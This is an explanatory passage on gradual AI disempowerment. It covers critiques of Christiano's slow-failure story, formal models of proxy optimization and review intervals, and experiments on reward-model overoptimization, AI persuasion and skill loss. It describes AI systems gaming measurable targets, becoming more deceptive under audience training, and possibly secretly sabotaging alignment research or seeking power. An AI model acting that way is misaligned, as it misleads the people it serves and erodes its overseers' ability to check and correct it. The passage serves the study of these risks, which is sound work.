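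Christiano disagreed fairly strongly about competition, but said his story doesn't require it to get stronger. Organizations with easily measured goals are more successful, so they control a growing share of resources. Long-term profit and survival are easy to measure too, so a firm can pursue a measurable goal without being short-sighted. This answers the worry about short-term targets better than the worry about obsolete data, because a company that wants to survive for twenty years still has to learn what works in a changing economy.

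Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes a broader criticism in *Why do we need social singularity?*, from August 2026. He argues that the gradual scenarios include feedback in which each loss of influence makes the next more likely, but leave out feedback that would slow the process. They show a society sliding toward catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", which he thinks is implausible. He expects people to organize for and against AI, to resist changes forced on them, and to adopt AI at different speeds in different countries, so history may branch, reverse or jump.

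The expectation of powerful AI could be enough to start this. Jedlička compares it to a bank run, in which customers who believe a sound bank will fail make it fail by withdrawing their money. He uses "social singularity" to mean a break in social life that people cause because they expect a technological singularity.

Jedlička's main targets are Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues, and his criticism fits Christiano less well. Repair is a form of corrective feedback, and *What failure looks like* includes populist pushes for reform and states that slow down. Christiano explains that these efforts fail because the reformers don't know what to change and the states that slow down fall behind. A defender of the whimper story can therefore say that it already includes opposition. However, Christiano says little about strikes, riots or civil conflict, which could lengthen or shorten the story.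 A ban on police AI might delay deployment by ten years, while a violent backlash might lead a government to hand its security forces to machines within months. Jedlička estimates no durations, so his paper is a better argument against any smooth timetable than against a particular number of years.

A similar dispute took place in the comments on Davidson's notes. A defender of *Gradual Disempowerment* offered the British monarchy as an example of an institution that gradually lost its power. Officials still collect taxes in the king's name, but he has almost no say in how the government spends them. Another commenter replied that the change had involved a lot of bloodshed. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave up most of their remaining power under the threat of revolution. On this account, the transfer took centuries, but much of the power changed hands in short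 crises.

In a written discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI alignment company Conjecture in December 2022, Christiano guessed how much delay public concern would cause. He expected three to six months if the risks looked significant but "kind of subtle", and one to two years in his median case among those that go badly. He thought longer delays would be hard to get for institutional, political and social reasons. He also expected alignment to receive 5% to 50% of total investment, while Alfour expected 1% to 5% and doubted that funders could tell useful research from useless research.

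The whimper story is a very clear case of a subtle risk, so three to six months seems like the relevant guess. The evidence Christiano thought would persuade AI companies was more dramatic, such as a test in which an AI system behaves well until it is able to incapacitate its overseer. A system that makes complaint forms longer wouldn't alarm anyone in the same way. Six months would lengthen a final period of one year by 50%, but a takeoff of thirty years by less than 2%. A pause in developing new AI lets human review catch up, but systems already in use keep pursuing their targets.

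### Whether AI would repair the damage

The third premise is that AI systems will do much of the repair work, and Shulman's objection depends on it. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, he wrote that the intermediate scenarios are unstable and lead to one extreme or the other. People with fairly aligned AI will immediately use it to make better-aligned AI and to reverse things like Facebook's manipulation of users for clicks. If people have lost the power to reverse such things, they will go on to lose nearly all control over the future.

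Shulman could imagine a mixed outcome in which AI systems take over the United States and China, Japan's AI and robot army stay under human control, and both kinds of state might then survive. But even in that outcome, no country would stay partway between human control and AI takeover.

If the middle is unstable, it should be short, but it could still exist. Christiano had already said that the last period in which people could act might look brief, and a year of failed repairs would fit both views. Shulman's objection to the story depends mostly on the word "immediately". It holds only if people start using AI for alignment, and succeed, before they lose the power to act on the results.

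A commenter called SoerenMind agreed that the world would eventually reach an extreme, but questioned whether it would do so "immediately". Somewhat aligned systems might aim at the wrong thing when people ask them to solve alignment. Asking them is most likely to work if people can check their solutions. But in that case, supervising AI was fairly easy to begin with, and there was never much of a catastrophe to explain. SoerenMind also saw a more optimistic possibility, in which each system helps to align a slightly more capable one, so people only have to get the first one right. He thought this was plausible but a big assumption. He asked what Christiano thought of Shulman's point, and Christiano didn't answer in that thread.

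Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, "somewhat" expected people to solve the problems of Part I by default. He thought the story depended on human reasoning staying as powerful as it was in 2019, even though people could use increasingly capable AI to improve it. Christiano's reply to a similar point from Ngo also counts against Shah's argument. Christiano agreed that AI would help people steer the future in many ways, but argued that automated reasoners get the same benefits, and that people can become much better at reasoning while their share of influence falls.

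Ngo objected that somebody could have written the same thing centuries ago about machines overtaking human muscle. Christiano answered that he saw no way for physical power to help with some long-term goals and not others, whereas automated reasoning might be easier to apply to goals that resemble the training objective. I think the disagreement depends mainly on whether this is true. Shah's expectation is reasonable if AI can help people find out whether crime has fallen about as well as it can help a department lower its figures. But if AI is much better at lowering the figures, giving everyone more help widens the gap.

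Davidson develops the instability argument further in his notes. He thinks disempowerment without deliberate power-seeking requires AI that stays somewhat misaligned, and he doubts that it would. During the years it takes for people to lose influence, they could set millions of superintelligent systems to work on alignment, each thinking more than 100 times as fast as a human. In three years, each system would do more than 300 years of thinking. If the systems are aligned well enough to make some progress, better-aligned AI does better alignment research, which leads to further progress. If they aren't, they may be secretly sabotaging the work, in which case the danger is an ordinary AI takeover.

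Davidson also considers systems that want good scores but have no interest in sabotage. They might produce poor alignment research that looks impressive, but they wouldn't stop people from improving the way they check it. He thinks people would probably notice the problem. They might then fix it or accidentally create AI that seeks power, though he allows that systems could keep pursuing good scores without seeking power.

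This case of AI that only wants good scores is very close to Christiano's story, and it is where the story is easiest to defend, because thinking faster doesn't speed up the gathering of every kind of evidence. People can simulate a policing policy or look at past cases, but directly testing whether it reduces crime over three years takes three years, however many AI researchers there are.

Christiano has also given reasons why the research might fail. In *Another (outer) alignment failure story* he assumes a huge amount of alignment work, with help from powerful AI, and sees a reasonable chance that the problem isn't very tractable. In his exchange with Ngo he said that people might also make a poor effort. He thought that if they were already spending a billion dollars a year on alignment, the result might well be a "catastrophic mess" of irrelevant work. His most important reason was acceleration.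 He found it quite plausible that massive investment would begin only five to ten years before a singularity, and that people would then run out of time.

A solution might also exist without anybody using it. One of the paper's defenders wrote in reply to Davidson that safer systems may perform much worse, in which case competition would stop people from adopting them. Davidson had already tried to make the best case for the other side, and he found further obstacles. Alignment might get harder as AI gets smarter and its work more complex. Countries might want to stop racing but be unable to verify each other's AI, because no country would let a rival's inspector, itself an unverified AI, examine its training data. People might also come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks.

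Davidson found the story more convincing than he had expected, but less worrying than AI that seeks power. To explain how everyone might end up dead, he supposed "many decades of cultural evolution" and growing competition. He doubted that culture would change so radically, because it often changes when older generations die, and he didn't expect them to die off in this future. A commenter replied that old people usually lose their influence well before they die, so culture might change faster.

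### The speeds that remain

Christiano's most direct concession is in *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, where he wrote that the story would be "significantly less scary" with a much slower takeoff, mostly because people would have time to solve the problems. A much faster takeoff would make it much scarier, though less of the danger would then come from a gradual process.

If his assumptions hold, the story fits best toward the short end of his 3-to-30-year range. In much less than three years, few institutions could come to depend on AI. In close to thirty years, people could see some ten-year targets fail and replace those targets. This doesn't set an exact upper limit, because extra years help only if people use them. If serious investment in alignment starts only ten years before the singularity, a thirty-year takeoff includes only ten years of serious repair.

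Shulman and Davidson doubt the story can last at any speed, because they expect AI either to fix the damage or to take over. Ngo and Shah also thought people would probably correct the problem, but they put less emphasis on a sudden split between the two outcomes. If Christiano is right that Yudkowsky sees a good chance of the whole transition taking a month, Yudkowsky rejects the range for a different reason. Kulveit and colleagues dispute only the upper limit, because extra decades to fix bad targets wouldn't help people who lose their influence to AI that works as intended.

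## Formal models of when correction falls behind

Davidson expects that people using AI will fix bad targets faster than new ones fail. Christiano doubts it, but neither gives a formula for how fast the fixes must be. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives one for a simplified world in which a person can act only through a robot and can't tell it everything they care about.

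### A proxy that nobody changes

In the model, the state of the world, s, is a list of L attributes, such as how safe a city is and how much its residents trust the police. The person's utility U rises with each attribute. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources, which the model represents with the constraint C(s) ≤ 0. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

The person gives the robot a proxy that covers only J of the L attributes. The robot then changes the world continuously and raises the proxy as high as the constraint allows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about how the robot works, so their main result holds for any optimization method that fits this description.

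Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. The designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

Suppose, as an invented example, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The squares add up to 100, and utility is 16. As the platform shifts resources toward the proxy, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. After that, the proxy keeps improving while utility falls. The process ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each, the other two at zero, and utility at 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

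Whenever the optimization converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum, because as long as the attribute is above that minimum, the robot can reduce it a little more and use the freed resources for something the proxy includes.

The platform's loss is small because its omitted attributes only fall to zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing the proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level if two conditions hold. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u is compact.) The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the first condition fails, there is some incomplete proxy that a robot can optimize forever while utility keeps returning to an acceptable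 level.

Diminishing returns can be enough to satisfy the first condition. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ), which is roughly the utility gained per unit of resources spent on it. The condition holds if three things are true:

- Each attribute's sensitivity never rises, and shrinks toward zero, as there is more of it.
- U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute.
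- Raising an attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit.

For example, a police force that has already cut reported burglaries by 90% may gain little from cutting them further, but a robot scored on that figure will still do so, using time that officers would have spent on crimes nobody reports.

"Eventually" could mean any length of time, so the same proof covers a robot that ruins a city in a week and one that takes a century.

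### How often people have to change it

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then let the person check the world at intervals of length δ and each time keep the proxy, replace it or switch the robot off. This doesn't help if the robot will destroy a huge amount of something valuable for a tiny gain in the proxy, because it can do unlimited harm within any interval. The only safe choice is then to switch it off immediately.

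They therefore assume that the robot is efficient, meaning that it sacrifices omitted attributes only to free resources for the proxy. The person puts the J attributes with the highest sensitivity in the proxy, since extra resources currently do the most good there. Around the present state there is then a region in which any efficient improvement in the proxy also raises true utility. If that region has radius r and the robot changes the world at a speed below ε, it travels less than εδ between reviews. The person is guaranteed to gain as long as εδ is smaller than r, or equivalently:

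δ < r/ε

A robot that works ten times as fast needs to be reviewed ten times as often. Suppose the platform in the example moves one unit a month, with distance measured across all four attributes. Utility peaks after a little over six months and falls below its starting value after nearly thirteen, so an annual review would find people still slightly better off than at the start. At ten units a month, utility peaks after about 20 days and falls below its starting value after about 39, more than ten months before the annual review.

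The formula gives a sufficient condition, so with a longer interval the person loses the guarantee, but harm isn't certain. The guarantee also ends once the J + 1 most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, because it is then unclear which of them to leave out.

The model's assumptions about people matter more for the whimper story. It assumes that at every review people see the true state of the world, know what they would value more of, and can still change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell stress that the robot must not hinder such changes. In Christiano's story, people stop seeing the true state when they stop understanding the systems, and their dependence on the systems makes changes very disruptive. The formula therefore applies only while people can still correct the proxy. If a city can judge its policing system only by the figures the system produces, reviewing it weekly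 instead of annually doesn't help.

Another solution is for the robot to leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy would then be a real gain, so correction would have no deadline. But the robot would have to protect things that nobody had listed, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider difficult.

In other models of failing proxies, the threshold depends on how common large errors are or how capable the agent is, rather than on time. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the true goal plus a random error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, optimizing the measure does little harm. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of the goal, the states that score highest tend to be worse on the goal. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a sufficiently capable agent that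 maximizes a fixed proxy causes a catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about what people want. A crude proxy can still be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited enough. Time matters indirectly in this model because AI keeps getting more capable, so a target that worked last year may fail this year even though nobody has changed it.

### Reliance and forgetting

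In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person never gets worse at reviewing. Two models from 2026 instead let people's influence or skill change as they use AI.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers an AI system that can only give advice, which a person follows some fraction of the time. In each round the system gives either its most helpful answer or a slightly less helpful one that makes the person rely on it more. In his numerical example, the less helpful answer lowers approval by 0.1 points now but raises reliance from zero to 1%, which adds 0.01 points in every later round because people who rely on the system rate it more highly. If each round counts 5% less than the one before, the added approval totals 0.097 points over a 15-round conversation and 0.102 over a 16-round one. A system that maximizes approval therefore never builds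 reliance in 15-round conversations but does in 16-round ones.

With the same numbers, if the relationship continues indefinitely and reliance doesn't fade, the system builds reliance for 64 rounds, until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time. That takes about two months at one round a day, or more than a year at one a week. Oberman shows that resetting the relationship often enough removes the incentive to build reliance, and that capping influence limits how much control the person can lose from then on. Neither measure undoes what the advice has already led the person to do. The model covers one person and one adviser, and leaves out skills that fade through disuse.

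*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) models how people's skills fade as they delegate tasks. Skill grows through practice on the tasks people still do themselves and decays at a rate β as they delegate. With full delegation, half the skill is lost after a time of 0.69/β. Park and colleagues estimated β from earlier research on particular skills. Their estimates imply half-lives of about eight months for doctors who examine colons with AI assistance, almost six years for the spatial memory of people who navigate by GPS, and 29 years for the skills of airline pilots. Each estimate rests on a single measured decline. For the pilots, Park and colleagues also treat a 38% failure rate on a test as a 38% loss of skill, which is a rough conversion.

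In one model, people's skills drop sharply once AI is about 85% as capable as human experts. In the simulations, people keep more than 80% of full skill as long as AI stays below 80% of expert level, but only 16% once it reaches 90%. The paper presents the threshold as a hypothesis derived from the model. It also converts benchmark scores to the same scale, treating the results as an upper bound on real competence, and puts GPT-4 at 86% in March 2023. If the threshold is real, AI may have crossed it years ago, and how long the loss of skill takes depends on the forgetting rates.

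Park and colleagues also write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. I don't think their equations establish this. Relearning starts slowly because people have little skill to build on, but it speeds up as skill returns. At the learning rate they fitted to school mathematics scores, if that rate is annual, going from zero to half of full skill takes about 350 years, or 35 years at ten times that rate. Medical students need roughly a decade to become competent doctors, but they have experienced doctors to teach them, so the recovery time depends heavily on whether any teachers are left.

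### The cost of checking

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) model the cost of checking a task as the reviewer's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the result to become clear, divided by the reviewer's experience. That time may be milliseconds for an error in code or years for a bad investment. More computing power makes tasks cheaper to automate but doesn't make the investment mature sooner, so the share of tasks worth automating can keep growing while the share worth checking stays the same.

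Catalini and colleagues call the difference between these shares the measurability gap, Δm. They represent alignment as a number τ between 0 and 1, which human effort raises and the gap lowers:

dτ/dt = (1 − τ)T − τηΔm

Here T is the human time spent on steering and checking, and η is how quickly unchecked AI systems drift from what people want. If the gap Δm stays constant, alignment settles at T/(T + ηΔm). With T at 0.2 and η at 1, alignment settles at 0.5 when the gap is 0.2 and at 0.25 when the gap is 0.6.

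This equation has no threshold beyond which alignment collapses. Alignment stays above zero as long as somebody is still checking, and it rises again if the gap narrows. But reviewers' experience can decline too, since people gain it partly by doing routine work that AI takes over. Paying for practice in simulations could replace some of that experience.

AI could also do the checking. Catalini and colleagues expect this to cut costs but to let through errors that the checking AI shares with the AI it checks. They assume that the drift rate becomes many times higher, but don't estimate the increase from data. Shah's view that AI will strengthen human reasoning in effect assumes that the increase is small.

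### How quickly review could fall behind

The following example is this reference's own, and its growth rates are invented. Suppose automated activity and human review capacity both grow exponentially, with activity doubling *a* times a year and capacity doubling *c* times a year. The share of activity that people can review then halves *a − c* times a year. It falls to a tenth of its starting value after 3.32 halvings, which takes 3.32/(*a* − *c*) years.

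| Activity doubles every | Review capacity doubles every | Years until the reviewable share falls to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 years | 1.2 |
| 4 months | 1 year | 1.7 |
| 4 months | 6 months | 3.3 |
| 2 years | 10 years | 8.3 |
| 2 years | 2 years | Never |

In the first row, activity grows about twelvefold in 1.2 years while capacity grows by less than a quarter. If capacity doubled every year instead of every four years, the share of activity reviewed would fall to a tenth only about five months later. A society that started with ten times as many reviewers as it needed could review everything for only the first 1.2 years, and the share would fall to a tenth 1.2 years after that. Growth rates matter much more than starting levels, and how fast delegated work is growing is an empirical question.

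The example also assumes that growth never stops. Jedlička criticizes accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming uninterrupted progress in AI, and the same objection applies here. If activity stopped growing for a year while capacity continued to grow, the figure in the first row would rise from 1.2 years to 2.3.

A falling share isn't necessarily dangerous, because people can review a sample. Checking 1,000 random decisions gives almost the same estimate of the error rate whether there are a hundred thousand decisions or a hundred million. If 5% are wrong, the estimate will usually be within about 1.4 percentage points of that. But a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 0.1% chance of including an error that occurs once in a million decisions. Sampling therefore works much better for common mistakes than for rare disasters. It also works only if reviewers can recognize a mistake.

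Tools that help reviewers would make review capacity grow faster, and some activity needs no review. For example, a system that keeps recalculating the same patrol route makes many more decisions but adds little for reviewers to check.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that people can control an AI system without inspecting every action if they limit what it may do and require separate authorization for important steps. A police department might never read most of its system's messages but still prevent it from closing a complaint without an officer's approval. They call it "control lag" when important changes to AI systems come faster than people can assess and respond to them. They point out that lag doesn't have to mean failure, since existing restrictions may cover a change, and a developer can delay a release until the safeguards are ready.

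### Low influence and lost influence

Even if people do lose control of most automated activity, they may be able to get it back. Sienicki and Sienicki separate three things that are easy to confuse:

- **How much influence people have now.** They write this as H_agency, on a scale from 0 to 1.
- **The chance of avoiding permanent loss.** They write this as Q_agency, the probability that people keep or regain meaningful influence after some hazardous process.
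- **Permanent loss itself.** People have lost meaningful influence, and no realistic way of restoring it will ever be available.

Suppose a ministry lets AI make all its decisions for two years but keeps its trained staff and its legal power to cancel the arrangement. It has very little influence over daily decisions but a high chance of regaining it. Another ministry still makes most decisions itself, but it has signed away its power to cancel and is about to lose the last people who could run the service without AI. It has more influence today and a worse chance of keeping it. Even a very poor chance of keeping or regaining influence doesn't show that the loss is permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki would also require an explanation of why no realistic way back remains.

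None of these models gives a date for the point of no return, when the loss becomes permanent. In the worked example, people could pass it before the reviewable share falls to a tenth, if an unreviewed decision hands the army to AI, or they might never pass it, even with the share at a thousandth. In Catalini and colleagues' equation, alignment can recover whenever the gap narrows. Park and colleagues' model comes closest to permanent loss because skill near zero returns so slowly, but it does return if people practice. This fits the view in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) that many small and often rational acts of delegation add up to a loss of control that may become irreversible in extreme scenarios.

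*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold", past which rebuilding human expertise would cost so much that institutions would have no rational reason to try. Governments acting together might still pay for it, so crossing the threshold would amount to dependence. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves, how deeply institutions have delegated and where they have lost capacity, and the paper leaves its value open. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues also list finding such thresholds as a research priority.

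## Experiments on failing proxies and fading human skill

The formal models don't establish how quickly a proxy fails in practice, or how quickly people lose the ability to notice. Researchers have run controlled experiments on both. They can observe a proxy's entire failure because it can happen within a single training run. The loss of human skill is harder to study, because any ten-year trial finished by now would have started before today's AI systems existed.

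### A proxy that fails during training

Having people judge every answer a chatbot gives during training would be too expensive, so developers ask people to compare some pairs of answers and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The chatbot then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. That score is a proxy for what people want, and developers would have to keep asking people to find out when the higher-scoring answers are no longer the ones people prefer.

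Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided the expense by using a large reward model in place of people. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and they treated its scores as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used 90% of the labels to train smaller proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the gold score, which the optimization did not use.

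The experiments used two optimization methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model itself, step by step, so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

Gao and colleagues measured how far the optimization had gone by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original system and the optimized one. The KL divergence is the average, over the optimized system's answers, of the logarithm of the optimized system's probability of giving the answer divided by the original system's. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence equals log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers and 10 for the best of 60,000.

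The gain in the gold score, R, follows a different curve for each method:

Best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α is roughly how much optimization helps at first, and β is how strongly the proxy misleads as the distance grows. On both curves, the gold score rises and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n curve using data on up to 1,000 answers, and the curve then closely predicted the results for up to 60,000.

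The curves also show how long the fall takes compared with the rise. In reinforcement learning, the gold score returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance at which it peaked, and distance grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps. So if the gold score peaked after 1,000 steps, all the benefit would be gone after about 2,700, unless the developers retrained the proxy along the way. With best-of-n sampling, the gold score falls much more slowly. If it peaked with 100 answers to choose from, it wouldn't return to its starting level until there were about five million.

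Gao and colleagues report steps and distances, but not how long the runs took. With models this small, a run would normally take hours or days. The peak of the gold curve is a measured counterpart of the safe distance in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's formula. It is expressed in units of change, so converting it to calendar time requires knowing the optimizer's speed.

Larger proxies held up for longer. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. The size of the language model made surprisingly little difference, since the gold score peaked at almost the same distance for models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. This is mildly reassuring for anyone who expects more capable systems to make proxies fail sooner, but Gao and colleagues tried only those two sizes. They also warn that their models were too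 weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for models that can.

The later paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments as the gold score. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), researchers in this area have often taken the proxy as given, without asking how much optimization a particular amount of preference data can support. A police department would need to know this before it let a system optimize for a crime target for a year.

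A gold model is also only a stand-in for people. One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" When the language model wrote ten answers, the proxy gave its highest score to "A sponge". With 100 answers, the proxy's top score went to one about tornadoes, which the gold model scored much lower. With 30,000, it went to one about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. Someone judging by the gold score would count that as an improvement.

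### Sales, votes and engagement

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested proxies much closer to those in Christiano's story. Two openly available language models, Qwen and Llama, each with 8 billion parameters, wrote pitches for products on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who each chose between two versions of a message.

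El and Zou then trained each model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. The results below come from a variant in which the model also learned to predict what audience members thought of both versions. Training was a single pass through 1,024 items. Afterwards, GPT-4o checked messages about new items for misrepresentation (in sales) or disinformation (in elections and social media), and human raters validated its accuracy.

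| Task | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Deceptive messages before training | Deceptive messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

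Deception mostly rose, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. The most striking number in the abstract is a 188.6% increase in disinformation. This is Qwen's social media result, and it means about three more deceptive posts in every hundred. (For sales and elections, the abstract combines gains and harms from different training runs, so the table is a better guide.)

Winning and deceiving were only loosely linked. Llama's posts became more popular and less deceptive. In the simpler variant of the sales training, Qwen did almost exactly as well as its untrained version, but its rate of misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43%.

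A simulated audience may not behave like a real one, so El and Zou also showed people pairs of product descriptions written by Llama. People preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56%), close to the simulated result.

Training updated the model once for every 16 examples, so one pass through 1,024 winning messages takes 64 updates, probably a few hours' work on suitable hardware. If a policing system could learn only from monthly crime figures, with one update a month, the same 64 updates would take more than five years. Donald Hobson expected problems to develop slowly for a similar reason. Training on a simulated audience avoids this delay. A police department could also avoid it by training its system on a simulation of how residents complain, but the system would then learn only the tricks that work in the simulation.

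Divergence therefore doesn't have to build up over years. A proxy's flaws are there from the first step, and how soon they do harm depends on how fast the system changes and how quickly it gets feedback. But both experiments measure how quickly a proxy fails when nobody is trying to repair it, and they leave out nearly everything that might stop the divergence. El and Zou's customers, for example, never receive the headphones they order, so they can't return them, write an angry review or sue.

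### Fourteen minutes of persuasion

Christiano's first example of an easily measured goal was persuading Bob to vote for Alice. In his story, skill at persuasion also keeps bad targets in place, because voters and regulators who can be persuaded won't insist on changing those targets.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) compared AI with increasingly skilled human persuaders over 18,978 text conversations. In three of the four experiments, participants in an online survey rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then chatted with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes and rated the proposal again. Nobody told them whether the persuader was human.

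AI moved people's ratings by about 13 points compared with a chat about something unrelated. Ordinary survey workers moved them by 4.7, professional canvassers by 6.9, the winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. After eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place, the debaters reached 9.7, but that improvement could be due to chance.

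The AI won mainly through volume. It replied with 294 words in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with the coached debaters. At full speed it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, more than two a minute, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up. This is a very small-scale example of limited review capacity, since one person can't check claims that quickly.

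In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by less than 7 pence.

Most of this persuasion wore off. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues again asked 2,782 people from the policy experiments for their opinions, a median of ten months after they took part. Among them, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was undetectable after four and a half months. Hackenburg and colleagues had preregistered the main experiments but not this follow-up.

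Two measurements aren't enough to tell how the effect declined between them. If it faded at a constant rate, it halved about every three and a half months. At that rate, the effect of a yearly conversation would almost vanish before the next one. Monthly conversations could build up to nearly six times the effect of a single one, but only if each worked as well as the first, which is doubtful because people who already agree have less room to move. Hackenburg and colleagues leave the effect of repetition to future research. It matters more to the whimper story than the effect of one chat, since a regulator would deal with the same systems every week for years. A regulator might also be harder to persuade than a paid survey participant, especially about their own field.

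### Learning less with AI help

Trials of AI assistance test whether people who rely on AI become less able to check its work, but they can't show when AI systems will become too complex to understand.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library that none of them had used before. A randomly chosen half could ask an AI assistant for help, including for the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or about three-quarters of a standard deviation. Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group, a slightly larger gap than 4.15 points out of 27.

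The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, which could easily be chance. The gap in scores was widest on questions about debugging, the skill people most need to catch an AI system's mistakes. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI got better at debugging because they ran into more errors and had to fix them on their own.

Quiz scores seemed to depend heavily on how people used the assistant. Four programmers who had it write the code averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code, but then asked it questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. The programmers also started with no knowledge of Trio, so *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* tested how well they gained a skill rather than whether they lost one.

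*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,222 people worked on fractions or reading comprehension, skills many of them already had. In each experiment, a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for most of the roughly 15-minute session. The assistant was then removed, and everyone worked on three more problems alone.

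| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone, after using AI | Solved alone, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second version | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first version probably exaggerates the effect, because Liu and colleagues excluded people who couldn't solve basic fraction problems, but those with AI could pass by copying its answers. In the second version, they first screened everyone with a test taken without AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipped problems was no longer statistically significant.

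The remaining gap is unlikely to be lost skill, because adults don't forget how to multiply fractions in fifteen minutes. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, which makes working alone feel harder. Such an effect could appear within minutes and disappear by the next morning. The researchers tested everyone immediately and acknowledge that they don't know whether the impairment lasts even a few hours, so they claim too much when they call the results "cognitive evidence" for gradual disempowerment.

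*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar short-term result for logic puzzles. People asked for more help when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse once it was taken away. Their later performance was more closely related to how much they still reasoned for themselves than to how often they asked for help.

### From one session to a profession

A few studies have followed people for longer. Liu and colleagues cite a randomized trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI for coursework showed a lasting drop in performance. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a study by Rani and colleagues in which people's accuracy, measured just after they used AI, declined over several weeks. That study had no comparison group without AI, so something else might explain the decline. A before-and-after study of doctors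 who perform colonoscopies has the same weakness.

Long trials are difficult partly because some people use AI even when told not to. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers in the group without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, 25% of participants still used it despite stricter warnings. Shen and Tamkin solved the problem by switching to another platform and watching recordings of people's screens, but a method that is practical for an hour would hardly be practical for five years.

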